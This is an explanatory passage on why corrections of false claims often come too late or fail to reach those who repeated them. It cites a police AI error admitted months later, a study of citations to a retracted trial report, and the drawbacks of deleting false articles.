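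Corrections often come too late to affect the decision. West Midlands Police admitted the Copilot error in January 2026, about two months after the match. Before that, the chief constable had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force used AI, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. OpenAI exposed the Iranian journalists 15 months after the earliest article it found. Some posts by one of them were still on the website Daily Kos when KIOS reported the story, but the site had removed them by the time Infobae covered it two days later.

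A correction also has to reach everyone who repeated the claim. Schneider and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of a clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted because its author falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they examined, 96% did not mention the retraction. They studied only one retracted paper, and some people citing it may have worked from old copies, but journals have a formal system for retractions, which most websites lack.

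Deleting a false article can make the problem worse, because copies stay online and anyone who follows a link to the original finds an empty page. A notice at the same address would tell readers why they shouldn't repeat the claim. The publisher could also write to the outlets that repeated it, which are easier to find if they credited the article.
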